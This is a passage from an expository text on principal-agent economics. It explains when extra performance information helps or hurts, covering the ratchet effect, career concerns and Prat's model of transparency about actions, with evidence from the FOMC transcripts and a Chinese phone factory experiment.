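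Limits on pay are a more ordinary reason for a signal to have no value. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that an informative signal is worthless if the principal cannot adjust the payment in response to it. In the work-or-shirk example, the principal uses the 0.9 and 0.1 log to pay 1.25 after a good record and nothing after a bad one.

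Now suppose an investigation follows each bad record. It clears the agent with probability 0.6 if the agent worked and 0.3 if the agent shirked. The result is informative, but the principal can't use it. The principal can't punish an agent who isn't cleared, because pay after a bad record is already at the floor. It also doesn't want to reward an agent who is cleared. A bad record followed by clearance has probability 0.06 after work and 0.27 after shirking, so rewarding that outcome would encourage shirking more than work. If the principal could impose fines and the agent disliked risk, the investigation would be useful, because the principal could avoid fining some agents who worked but got bad records.

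Harris and Raviv (1979) find no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral agent who can bear any loss, because a franchise contract already solves the incentive problem.

When a contract leaves out an informative signal, the omission may be a mistake, but it may also mean that the signal does not bear on the manager's strongest temptation, or that pay cannot respond to it. This matters because, as Chaigneau and colleagues point out, researchers have judged whether chief executives' pay is efficient by checking for such omissions.

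### When the agent can fine-tune every measure

These models all give the agent a fixed list of actions, each with its own probabilities for every signal. The principal can use the log entry to get careful work because neither shortcut can produce that entry more than a tenth of the time. A more recent theory lets the agent fine-tune the joint distribution of all the performance measures, including those a contract cannot use.

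The best contract now uses a measure as evidence about the outcome the principal values, whereas Holmstrom's uses it as evidence about the agent's action. If a contract can depend directly on that outcome, no other measure has any value, however much it reveals about effort. Otherwise, a measure is valuable if it improves the principal's estimate of the outcome. In our example, the principal cares about damage that appears years later, so the log entry would be worth paying for only if it helped predict that damage.

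The theory could explain why executives' contracts depend on only a few accounting, market or nonfinancial measures even though firms collect far more data. How well it fits other jobs depends on how freely the agent can change one measure without changing the rest. A repairman who can choose how carefully to maintain a machine, but not which part will fail first, fits Holmstrom's model better.

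## When the principal cannot commit to ignoring what it learns

The replication argument works only if the principal sticks to its original rule after seeing the extra data. Suppose a manager threatens to dismiss anyone who misses a target, then learns that a worker who missed it is very able and had bad luck. Dismissing the worker would hurt the firm, so the manager will want to forgive the miss. Workers who expect to be forgiven have less reason to work hard.

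*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) showed that a principal who cannot commit to ignoring what it learns can lose from cheaper information about an agent's performance. In the model, as summarized in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the principal publicly chooses how accurately to monitor the agent's ability. The agent works hard to look able if monitoring is poor, but gains less from hard work if monitoring is accurate, because the principal will find out how able the agent is anyway.

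### Forgiving bad luck

A simple model shows how forgiveness can weaken the agent's incentives. An agent can work on a project at a cost of e. An early signal about the project is good with probability p if the agent works, and always bad if the agent does not. The principal then continues or stops the project, and the agent gets a reward R only if the project continues. A project with a bad signal is still sound with probability g, whether or not the agent worked.

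If the principal sees only the early signal, it stops every project with a bad one. The agent expects pR − e from working and nothing from shirking, so it works if

R ≥ e/p.

Now suppose the principal can also monitor the project and find out whether it is sound. After a bad signal it checks, and continues if the project is worth saving. An agent who shirks now gets the reward with probability g, and one who works gets it with probability p + (1 − p)g. Working raises the chance of the reward by only p(1 − g), so the agent works if

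R ≥ e/[p(1 − g)].

With e = 1 and p = g = 0.5, monitoring raises the required reward from 2 to 4. A principal that can pay at most 3 can therefore get the agent to work only if it does not monitor.

In the model, the agent's reward must depend on the project continuing. If a contract could pay a bonus for the good signal itself, the principal could save sound projects without rewarding shirkers. Such a contract may be impossible, either because a court cannot verify the signal or because the reward, such as keeping one's job, comes only if the project continues.

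The principal may even do better when monitoring costs more. Suppose that, before paying the agent, it earns 10 from a project with a good signal and 5 from a sound project with a bad signal. Unsound projects lose so much that it would never risk continuing one without checking. The agent's reward, R, has no cap. After a bad signal, a check has a 0.5 chance of finding a sound project, which brings in 5 − R, so the principal checks if 0.5(5 − R) exceeds the cost of the check.

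| Cost of a check | Best reward for the principal | Does it check after a bad signal? | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Yes | 3.25 |
| 0.25 | 4 | Yes | 3.125 |
| 1 | 3 | No | 3.5 |
| 1.5 or more | 2 | No | 4 |

If a check costs 1.5, the principal doesn't want to check even when the reward is only 2. The agent knows this and works for 2. If a check costs 1, the principal would be tempted to check at a reward of 2, so it raises the reward to 3 to make saving a project less profitable. The principal never pays for a check in either case. When checks are free, it can't resist them and has to offer 4 to get any effort.

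This depends on how much the principal gains from saving sound projects. If they were worth 9 instead of 5, the principal could check for free, pay no reward and accept that the agent will shirk. Its average payoff would be 4.5, more than the 4 it gets when checks are too expensive to use.

The problem can also arise without hidden effort. In a later working paper, *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (2009), Crémer finds that cutting the flow of information to the principal can also give the agent stronger incentives to reveal what it privately knows. Aghion and Tirole mention two related arguments from the early 1990s. Riordan argued that a well-informed principal can take the value of investments the agent has made for the principal's benefit. Schmidt, writing on privatization, argued that poor information helps a principal avoid renegotiating a long-term contract.

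### When both sides want to change the contract

A court that enforces contracts doesn't solve this commitment problem. Suppose a contract says that every project with a bad early signal must stop. If a check then shows that one of these projects is sound, the principal and the agent both want to continue it. They can agree to replace the contract, which economists call renegotiation. Courts normally protect each party from changes it hasn't agreed to, but here both parties agree.

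Yet renegotiation can also make extra data more useful. Hermalin and Katz (1991), the source of the implementability test, studied a principal who sees something about the agent's effort but can't prove it in court. They found that such data can help if the parties can renegotiate after the agent acts and before the results come in.

For example, suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if it shirks. The agent's utility is the square root of its pay, minus 1 if it works. A contract that pays 6.25 for success and nothing for failure is just enough to make the agent work. The utility of 6.25 is 2.5, so raising the chance of success by 0.4 adds 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 to expected utility, which offsets the 1 lost by working. Average pay is 5, but the agent dislikes the risk and would accept a sure 4 instead.

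If the principal sees that the agent worked, it can offer to replace the original contract with a guaranteed payment of 4 before anyone knows whether the project has succeeded. The agent accepts, and the principal saves 1 on average. If the agent shirked, the original contract is worth only as much to the agent as a guaranteed 1, so the principal offers 1. The agent has the same incentive to work as before but no longer bears any risk. The principal never has to prove what it saw, because a court has to enforce only the original contract and the new fixed payment.

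Without the data, renegotiation would remove the agent's incentive to work. A principal who believed the agent had worked would still want to offer a guaranteed 4, and a shirker would gladly accept it. The agent would expect this offer and therefore shirk.

Data on effort help in Hermalin and Katz's setting because the new offer is worse for an agent who shirked. In the model with the early signal, the check shows whether a project is sound, which does not depend on effort, so an agent who shirked benefits from forgiveness too. It therefore matters a great deal to a principal who cannot commit whether new data reveal the agent's conduct or something else that makes the principal want to be lenient.

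Even when the principal can see what the agent did, renegotiation may be harmful if the agent has invested in an asset that is worth more to the principal. Once the agent has spent the money, the principal can hold out for a low price. *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* finds that an option contract can still produce the best outcome if the investment also makes the asset valuable enough to the agent, because this strengthens the agent's bargaining position.

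### The ratchet effect

An employer who learns that a worker is very productive may be tempted to raise the target or cut the rate of pay. A worker who expects this has a reason to hold back, and economists call the result the ratchet effect.

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, quote a worker Stanley Mathewson interviewed for a 1931 book. When pieceworkers in one department of a tire plant raised their earnings to $12 a day, management immediately cut the rate. The workers then took care not to earn more than $7, though they could have done much more work.

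*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) analyzes a regulator who oversees a firm for two periods. The firm's cost in each period is its basic cost, which only the firm knows, minus the effort its manager puts into saving money. The regulator sees the final cost, reimburses it and adds a payment. The regulator can't commit in the first period to the payments it will offer in the second, and the firm can quit at any time.

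Suppose an efficient firm has a basic cost of 9.9 and a less efficient one has 10. Effort x costs the manager x²/2, so the best level of effort is 1, which lowers the firms' final costs to 8.9 and 9. If the efficient firm reveals its type in the first period, the regulator will ask for a cost of 8.9 in the second and pay the manager 0.5, which just covers the effort.

The efficient firm can instead imitate the inefficient one by producing at a cost of 9. This takes an effort of only 0.9, which costs the manager 0.405. In the second period, the regulator believes the firm is inefficient and pays it 0.5 to produce at a cost of 9 again, so the manager makes a profit of 0.095.

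If both periods matter equally, no difference in first-period payments keeps both firms honest. The efficient firm would have to be paid at least 0.19 more for a cost of 8.9 than for a cost of 9, half to cover the extra effort and half to make up for the lost future profit. But the less efficient firm can also get its cost down to 8.9, with an effort of 1.1, and that costs its manager only 0.105 more than reaching 9. It would take the larger payment and quit before the second period.

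With only two possible firms, the regulator could solve this by asking for first-period costs about 0.95 apart instead of 0.1, but then at least one firm would make far too much or too little effort. Laffont and Tirole let the basic cost take any value within a range, so a firm can always imitate a slightly less efficient one. They prove that no first-period scheme can then get every firm to reveal its efficiency. If the range is narrow, the regulator's best scheme leaves many firms of different efficiency hard to tell apart.

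A regulator that could commit would do better by offering the best one-period scheme twice, without using what it learned in the first period to change the second. Laffont and Tirole think regulators often can't do this, because one administration cannot bind the next. Private employers have a similar problem when they cannot describe future tasks or technologies well enough to write them into a contract.

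In this model, the agent knows from the start how hard the job is. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* instead considers a principal and an agent who are equally unsure about it. If the agent secretly shirks, the poor result makes the principal think the job is hard, and the agent can expect easier terms later. The principal needs steeper incentives to prevent this, but those also tempt the agent to work too hard now, collect the money, and quit if the principal concludes the job is easy. When effort can take any value in a range, the principal can't get the agent to choose any first-period effort between the lowest and highest levels.

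### Comparing one agent with another

Comparisons between agents normally help with incentives. If two salespeople work in the same town and both have a bad month, the cause is probably the local economy, and an employer can avoid punishing either for it. But Meyer and Vickers (1997), in *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives*, show that comparisons also affect the inferences about each agent that the principal will use later. This effect can add to the benefit of insuring agents against bad luck or work against it, and may matter more.

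The ratchet effect gets worse if comparison makes the principal attribute more of an agent's output to ability. Suppose ability and luck are normally distributed and vary by the same amount. A principal who sees only one agent will attribute half of any extra output to ability. If the principal also sees a second agent, whose ability is unrelated to the first's but whose luck has a correlation of 0.8 with the first's, that agent's output helps the principal estimate the first agent's luck. The principal then attributes about 60% of the first agent's extra output to ability. Extra effort therefore raises the agent's future target by more, which gives the agent a stronger reason to hold back.

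If the agents' abilities have a correlation of 0.8 and their luck is unrelated, the share falls to about 40%. The principal can learn much about one agent's ability from the other's output, so the agent has less to fear from producing more. Comparing agents is therefore most likely to worsen the ratchet effect when they face the same luck, which is also when employers have good reason to use comparisons to insure them against it. An agent that wants to look able to get a better job elsewhere would respond in the opposite way.

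### Do people hold back?

Charness and colleagues tested the ratchet effect with 159 participants. Some played firms that rented out a food stand, and others played able workers who ran it. A computer played the less able workers. In the first stage, every firm charged a low rent and saw whether its worker's output was high or low. In the second stage, which counted for twice as much, the firm could charge a low or a high rent.

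An able worker earned 35 from high output in the first stage and 22.5 from low output. In the second stage, the worker could earn at most 34 at the high rent, compared with 70 at the low rent. Revealing high ability and paying the high rent therefore gave a total of 69, while hiding it and paying the low rent gave 92.5.

Able workers chose low output about 4% of the time when the game had one stage and 61% of the time when it had two. In the two-stage game, firms charged the high rent after 92% of high outputs and only 12% of low ones, so a worker who hid their ability could expect about 88 in total, compared with about 72 for one who revealed it.

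Competition almost stopped able workers from hiding their ability. When two firms competed for each worker, able workers chose high output every time, since a firm that charged too much could lose them to its rival. When two workers competed for each firm, able workers chose high output 88% of the time, since a worker who might not be hired again has less to gain from hiding their ability.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Charness and colleagues report that Chaudhuri found little sign of a ratchet effect in 1998, as most agents revealed their type and many principals failed to exploit it. In 1999, Cooper and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in which students and Chinese factory managers played planners and firm managers. They found a ratchet effect, though participants took some time to learn how revealing their type would hurt them.

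Cardella and Depew (2018), in *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, gave participants a real task and paid them for each unit of output. Participants held back output when the experimenters judged each person's productivity separately, but much less when they judged the group's. With group evaluation, one person's restraint has little influence on the future pay rate, and everyone else shares the benefit. The ratchet effect returned when participants could communicate.

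The effect was far weaker in a real warehouse. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, persuaded a firm to assign some of its 1,294 new workers at random to a bonus scheme in which working faster would raise their future targets. A model of fully rational workers predicted that output would fall by at least 5.5%, but it fell by 0.1%, which was not statistically significant. In another experiment, with 1,447 workers over ten months, output fell by 1%.

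These workers did care about money, since their effort had risen by 12.5% when the firm first added bonuses with fixed targets to their hourly wages. But few of them noticed how their current speed would affect their future pay, which worked to the firm's advantage. In online experiments with the same workforce, 19% mentioned this effect when describing the best strategy under the complicated scheme, compared with 44% under a simpler one. Workers also held back more under the simpler scheme.

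I take the laboratory results as evidence of what people do when they understand the ratchet, and the warehouse results as a reason not to assume that they understand it. It is harder to show that managers respond to the ratchet. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, shows that the tests in earlier studies can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists. It proposes testing instead whether good past performance makes managers see their new targets as harder to meet.

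### A superior who knows enough to overrule

An informed principal can also discourage an agent whose job is to find out what should be done. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. If a chief executive has the right to reject any proposal from a division but knows too little about the alternatives to do so, the division manager has real authority.

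In their model, the principal and the agent each try to learn which of several projects is best. If the principal finds out, it picks its own favorite. Otherwise, it approves whatever an informed agent proposes, since a project it picked without information might be much worse. Let E be the probability that the principal is informed, and b the agent's benefit from its favorite project. The agent's expected gain from learning about the projects is (1 − E)b, so the more often the principal is informed, the less effort the agent puts into searching.

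Suppose the principal earns 100 from its own favorite project and 90 on average from the agent's, and the agent's search succeeds with probability 1 − E, where E is the probability that the principal is informed. A principal who is never informed earns 90. One who is informed half the time earns only 72.5, even if its information is free, because the agent then succeeds only half the time, and a quarter of the time neither of them knows what to do. The principal has to be informed about 89% of the time to earn 90 again.

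A principal who is always informed earns 100 and doesn't need the agent's search. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect principals to keep control of activities they know very well from experience. Information hurts principals who know enough to interfere often but still need the agent's initiative.

The agent may also try to keep the principal uninformed. In the model, it will share information that makes the principal's investigation easier only if the fraction of b it expects when the principal chooses exceeds its own chance of finding a good project. For example, an agent that expects 30% of b when the principal chooses, and whose own search succeeds half the time, will withhold the information.

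None of this applies to ordinary monitoring for theft or tax evasion, where, as Aghion and Tirole point out, both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking makes the agent behave better. Their basic model assumes that the agent doesn't respond to performance pay. If the agent does respond, profit sharing can restore some of the initiative that the principal's interference removes.

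### Ways to restore commitment

Long-term contracts are the most direct remedy. A contract that fixes the reward for future performance protects an efficient firm from the ratchet, because the regulator can't cut the reward unless the firm agrees. But under a good one-period scheme, the regulator asks less efficient firms for too little effort so that efficient firms gain less by imitating them. Once a firm has shown that it is inefficient, it and the regulator can both gain by agreeing on more effort. If efficient firms expect this, imitation becomes attractive to them again.

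Contracts can also limit when the principal may end the relationship. *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard* (Bozzoli and Pommey, 2026) studies a principal who privately learns, after the agent has made its effort, how costly it would be to continue. Strong termination rights let the principal leave when continuing would be too costly, but they weaken the agent's incentive to work.

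Parties who know they will renegotiate can plan for it. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation*, by Watson, Miller and Olsen, presents a simple model in which the best contract calls for mild monitoring now and intense monitoring in all later periods. Each period, the parties replace the contract with a new one of the same form, so the intense monitoring happens only if they fail to agree.

Another approach is to give the decision to somebody who knows less. Cowen and Glazer (1996), in *More monitoring can induce less effort*, suggest that firms may benefit from regularly bringing in new managers, because talented workers then have to prove themselves again. Aghion and Tirole suggest handing decisions to a manager whose aims lie between the owner's and the agent's. When such a manager overrules the agent, the agent loses less and so is less discouraged. The owner could go further and give the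 agent the right to decide.

However, the owner must then not take the decision back. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. On this view, delegation inside a firm requires the commitment it was supposed to provide. Handing the decision to a separate company is a more credible commitment because that company has its own legal rights.

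The principal could instead make the data expensive to obtain. In the example with the early signal, raising the cost of a check from nothing to 1.5 restores the original incentives. Aghion and Tirole describe several arrangements with a similar effect. A superior with many subordinates has less time to investigate each one, and requiring several superiors to agree makes intervention harder. A principal may also let the agent proceed without approval but keep the right to stop the project later at a high cost. It will then step in only when the stakes are large, so the agent has more initiative than if it needed approval first.

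A principal's limits on its own access to information must be hard to get around. If the principal can easily and secretly get access after the agent has acted, the limits won't convince the agent that it will stay uninformed. It also helps if the agent can see how much access the principal has, as in Crémer's 1995 model, where the principal publicly chooses its monitoring technology.

Deleting old records is a stricter version of the same idea, and it works well against the ratchet effect. Suppose Laffont and Tirole's regulator paid the firm for the first period and then deleted all record of its costs. The regulator would begin the second period knowing only what it knew at the start, so it would choose the same one-period scheme again, just as a regulator with full commitment would. The firm would have no reason to hold back in the first period, provided the regulator could not recover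 the record.

That condition could easily fail. An efficient firm that keeps its own accounts could still run up high costs in the first period, then show the accounts to the new regulator in the hope of an easier target. A deletion rule therefore has to cover the agent's copies as well as the principal's, or forbid the principal to consider the agent's copies.

Cowen and Glazer give another reason for the principal to start afresh and ignore early reports. Suppose an agent will win a promotion if its record over the whole year is good enough. After several good reports it can relax, because the promotion is nearly certain, and after several bad ones it may give up. If the principal ignored the early reports, the agent would have a reason to work in both cases. They add that the principal might only pretend to ignore them, but an agent who saw through this would go back to relaxing or giving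 up.

Deletion also destroys data the principal could have used. A firm that wipes its performance records every year protects its best workers from higher targets, but then it can't use those records to identify them when it chooses a new manager. It could keep the records for promotions and bar the people who set targets from seeing them, if it can enforce that separation.

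## When the agent works for its reputation: seeing actions and seeing results

Records kept for promotions affect how people work even if no contract mentions the records. A manager who wants a better job, or a politician who wants another term, tries to appear competent to whoever will decide. Economists call this motive career concerns. Unlike the ratchet effect, career concerns give agents a reason to work harder, because a good record brings better pay or a better job.

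In models of career concerns, the principal judges the agent's ability from whatever it knows, then pays, keeps or replaces the agent based on that judgment, without tying pay to particular signals. It can't preserve the old incentives by promising to ignore new data, because the data will change its judgment anyway. Extra data may therefore help or hurt, depending on whether they concern the agent's ability, results or actions.

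### Working to look able

Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, models a manager whose output in each period is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers see output but not effort. They compete to hire the manager, so the wage in each period equals the output they expect. Nobody, including the manager, knows the manager's ability, so high output raises employers' estimate of it and therefore raises future wages.

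The size of the raise depends on how employers divide an unexpectedly good result between ability and luck. If ability has variance V and luck has variance N, they attribute V/(V + N) of any extra output to ability. A manager with one more period to work will increase effort until the cost of another unit of effort equals V/(V + N).

Suppose both variances are 1, so that an extra unit of output raises the next wage by 0.5. If employers start measuring output more accurately and N falls to 0.25, the raise becomes 0.8 and the manager works harder. If they instead receive a report on the manager's ability before the work begins, and V falls to 0.25, the raise is only 0.2. The incentive to work is weaker because employers already know the manager's ability more precisely, so output changes their estimate of it less.

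An accurate measure of output makes effort worthwhile today, but it also reveals the manager's ability sooner, which reduces the reward for effort later. If both variances are 1, employers give the first output a weight of 1/2 when it arrives, but they give the tenth a weight of only 1/11. Holmstrom shows that effort falls toward zero over time if ability never changes. If ability drifts, employers always have something new to learn, and the manager keeps working.

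Employers know how much effort to expect from the manager and allow for it when they judge ability, so the effort doesn't fool them. But a manager who worked less than expected would look less able than they are, so the manager has to keep up the effort.

Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that career concerns could often replace incentive contracts. Holmstrom finds that career concerns produce the right amount of effort only under narrow conditions. For example, the manager must not mind risk and must care about future wages as much as present ones. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some errors in the mathematics, but the results did not change qualitatively.

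### When a coarser record gets more effort

In Holmstrom's model, more accurate data on output always strengthen career concerns. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, show that this does not hold in general, using examples in which the agent works harder when the principal sees a coarser signal.

In a simple example, a researcher is equally likely to be good or bad. Good researchers make a breakthrough half the time, however hard they work, and bad ones never do. Researchers who don't make a breakthrough have an ordinary success half the time if they work hard, and never if they don't.

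If the employer sees the exact result, hard work does nothing for the researcher's reputation. A breakthrough proves that the researcher is good. After either an ordinary success or a failure, the probability that the researcher is good is 1/3. Since hard work can only turn a failure into an ordinary success, a researcher who cares only about reputation will not work hard.

Now suppose the employer learns only whether the project succeeded. It can no longer tell an ordinary success from a breakthrough, so a researcher with an ordinary success gets some of the credit for a breakthrough. If the employer expects hard work, it puts the probability that the researcher is good at 0.6 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. Hard work raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.625, which raises the employer's estimate by 0.1 on average. If the researcher values that gain more than avoiding the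 effort, the researcher works hard under this coarser record.

The coarse record works here because the best result is evidence of ability but not of effort. *Information Design and Career Concerns* (Rodina, 2017) gives conditions under which fully disclosing output gets the most effort from an agent that does not randomize. Better results must be stronger evidence of both effort and ability, and results must reveal more about ability when the agent works harder.

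Rodina argues that Dewatripont and colleagues missed the last condition because they held fixed how much effort the employer expects. That expectation affects what the employer infers from a success. On a difficult task, only people who work hard succeed, and able people succeed more often, so hard work makes the result more informative about ability. On a routine task, everyone who works hard succeeds, so an employer who expects hard work learns nothing about ability from a success. If the last condition fails, then at some costs of effort people put in more effort under a noisy record than under an exact one.

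### Why an agent may ignore what it knows

For agents whose main job is to make good decisions, judgment may matter more than effort. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) distinguishes data on such an agent's actions from data on its results. For a fund manager, the action is the choice of investments and the result is the return. Prat finds that data on results help the principal, but data on actions can hurt.

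In Prat's example, the state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the agent has to choose the matching action. The agent is good or bad, also with equal odds, and does not know which. Before acting, it privately receives a signal of 0 or 1. A good agent always gets the signal 1 when the state is 1, but its signal is a coin toss when the state is 0. A bad agent's signal is a coin toss in both states. A good agent is like a fund manager who always recognizes a coming boom but, when no boom is coming, can only guess.

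The principal wants the agent to follow its signal. A signal of 1 is right with probability 3/5, and a signal of 0 with probability 2/3. An agent that follows its signal succeeds with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 0. Its overall probability of success is 5/8, compared with 1/2 for an agent that always plays 1.

However, the agent cares only about how likely the principal thinks it is to be good, and a signal of 1 is better evidence of ability than a signal of 0. A good agent gets a signal of 1 three-quarters of the time, and a bad agent gets it half the time. The principal therefore believes the agent is good with probability 3/5 after a signal of 1 and 1/3 after a signal of 0.

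Suppose the principal sees both the action and the result. It can then work out the state. If it expects the agent to follow its signal, it forms these beliefs:

| Action | State | Probability that the agent is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

An agent with a signal of 0 knows that the state is 0 with probability 2/3. If it plays 0, the principal will on average put the probability that it is good at

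2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

If it plays 1, the average is

2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 5/9.

The agent plays 1, although it knows that 1 is probably wrong, because playing 0 would prove that it is bad if the state is 1. If the state is 0, playing 1 does not hurt its reputation, because good and bad agents are equally likely to guess wrong in that state.

Following the signal is therefore not an equilibrium when the principal sees actions. Prat proves that no equilibrium has the agent's action depend on its signal, even if the agent randomizes. The agent takes the same action whatever its signal, and the principal's success rate is 1/2.

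Now suppose the principal sees only whether the action was right. If the agent follows its signal, a good agent succeeds with probability 3/4 and a bad one with probability 1/2, so the principal believes the agent is good with probability 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. (Prat prints 2/5 for failure, but Bayes' rule gives 1/3, and the argument is unaffected.) The agent now does best for its reputation by trying to be right. After a signal of 0, its expected reputation is 0.51 if it plays 0 and 0.42 if it plays 1, so it follows its signal, and the principal's success rate rises to 5/8.

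When the principal sees actions as well as results, it can no longer get an outcome that was available when it saw results alone. It also learns less about the agent. Good and bad agents behave alike when their actions are visible and succeed equally often, so the principal still thinks the agent is good with probability 1/2. If it sees only results, it can replace agents that fail. With replacements drawn from the same pool, its next agent, whether retained or new, is good with probability 0.5625.

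In the other career-concerns models and in Crémer's, better information may make the agent work less, but it still helps the principal identify able agents. In Prat's model, it makes the agent's decisions worse and also makes able agents harder to identify.

### When to look at actions

In Prat's model, the principal does better not seeing the agent's actions when one signal is much better news about the agent's ability than the other. If the principal could see them, an agent with the less flattering signal would act as if it had received the other one. When the two signals are about equally good news, the agent follows its signal whether or not the principal can see its actions. The principal is then better off seeing them, because they help it judge the agent's ability.

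For example, suppose a good agent gets better at recognizing state 0, while everything else stays the same. If it recognizes state 0 less than three-quarters of the time, the principal does better not to see its actions. Above that level, an agent that gets a signal of 0 has enough to gain from being right, so the principal should observe its actions.

To conceal the action, the principal must also be able to commit to not looking at it. Once the agent has followed its signal, the principal would like to check the action. In the original example, this would reveal that any agent that played 0 in state 1 was certainly bad. Prat points out that the principal gains most from looking afterward in the same cases where it should have promised not to look. An agent that expects the principal to break the promise will conform, much as agents stop working when they expect the principal to forgive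 them.

The principal can occasionally check the agent's action without doing harm. In Prat's example, if the principal always sees the result and checks the action at random, the agent still follows its signal as long as the chance of a check is no more than 2/7 (about 29%). If the principal sees the result only half the time, the limit falls to 2/13 (about 15%). Prat proves that this limit never falls as results become easier to see. An agent that ignores its signal in order to look good is more likely to fail, but the failure hurts its reputation only if the principal finds out.

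Principals should therefore be wary of looking at decisions before they can see the consequences. Prat notes that more than 30 countries had open-government codes, all of which allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. Sweden, which has the oldest such law, gives citizens no right to information about a decision until the government implements it.

Prat also cites a 1992 comparison by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, in which American pension funds seemed to earn less on their shares than mutual funds, although professionals monitored the pension funds more closely. Mutual fund investors typically looked only at yearly returns, whereas pension fund clients also asked managers to explain their strategies. The comparison fits the model, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways that could affect returns.

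### Publishing the Federal Reserve's transcripts

A better test comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. The committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed that the staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the staff had kept written transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings.

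Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared what 19 members said in the four years before and the four years after this discovery. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used a computer model to sort the language into 40 topics. They analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members presented views of the economy that they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded.

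In the policy discussion, members asked 29% fewer questions after the change, made 16% fewer statements and used 45% more numbers. These differences may partly reflect other changes around that time. For example, the staff had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, and the state of the economy affects what a central bank talks about.

Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Outsiders already know a good deal about a veteran's ability, so a newcomer has more to gain from impressing them, as in Holmstrom's model. The table shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the average before November 1993.

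| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
| Overlap with colleagues' topics | −1% to −7% | +5.5% on one of three measures |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more thoroughly, since they brought more data and a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy. But when they had to respond to Greenspan, they spoke less often and kept to a narrower range of topics. Their language also became less like that of members who disagreed with Greenspan.

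To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how well each member's topics predicted what the others would talk about later. By this measure, newcomers gained influence over the whole committee and over Greenspan in particular. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was probably larger than the harm from conformity. When they repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost no effects, so the results probably don't reflect an earlier trend.

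The study fits Prat's mechanism quite well in one respect. The public could already see the committee's decisions and how the economy performed, and the transcripts added a record of what each member had said. Newcomers conformed in the part of the meeting where they had a clear position to conform to.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Hansen and colleagues inferred disagreement from the topics members discussed. When they used an existing record of dissent that a researcher had compiled by reading the transcripts, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant, though it was in the same direction. Influence is also an imperfect measure of good advice, because colleagues may take up a topic without making a better decision.

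The extra preparation is closer to the effort in Holmstrom's model than to anything in Prat's, where the agent gets its signal for free. Because the transcripts are published after a five-year delay, outsiders already know how the economy turned out when they read them. In Prat's model this makes conformity less attractive, so immediate publication might have made newcomers conform more.

In 2008, Meade and Stasavage studied the same event and found that members became less willing to disagree with the chairman. They compared all members before and after the change, without separating newcomers from veterans. Warsh raised another concern in 2014, that inexperience might matter only in a member's first six months. Hansen and colleagues checked this by leaving out each member's first few meetings, and their results weakened somewhat but mostly held.

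Theory does not always predict conformity, either. Hansen and colleagues explain that agents who know how able they are may take unusual positions to look confident, and that greater transparency can encourage this too.

### Curtains around factory lines

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a factory in southern China that was then the second largest maker of mobile phones in the world. Managers could see across floors the length of several football fields. Three students first worked on the production lines for a month without revealing that they were researchers. Their coworkers taught them faster ways to do the job, and to switch to the official methods whenever a manager came near. One shortcut for applying barcode stickers was at least four times as fast as the approved method.

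Bernstein then ran an experiment on 16 lines making wireless data cards. Each line had a day shift and a night shift. He chose two lines at random and, at a worker's suggestion, surrounded them with curtains for five months. Managers could no longer watch these workers from across the floor, but they could still follow output and defects by computer.

Average output on the curtained lines rose 11%, from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour. On the other lines it fell from 219 to 218. The estimated gain is about 15 to 17 units an hour, or 7 to 8%, after adjusting for lasting differences between lines.

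The gain is unlikely to have come from workers trying harder because they knew researchers were studying them. The night shift thought the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing, and its output rose even more than the day shift's. The workers also had no financial reason to produce more, since they earned a flat rate for each shift.

The curtains come close to Prat's remedy, because they hid the workers' actions and left their results visible. But Prat's agent conforms to look able, whereas these workers followed the official methods mainly to avoid trouble or having to explain a better method to managers who would want proof that it worked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hiding actions can improve results, but weaker evidence about the role of reputation.

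Workers gave three reasons for the gain, which they thought mattered about equally. They could fix temporary problems without attracting attention, try out new methods, and stop losing time to interruptions and to hiding what they did. Fewer interruptions would help even a worker who did not care what managers thought.

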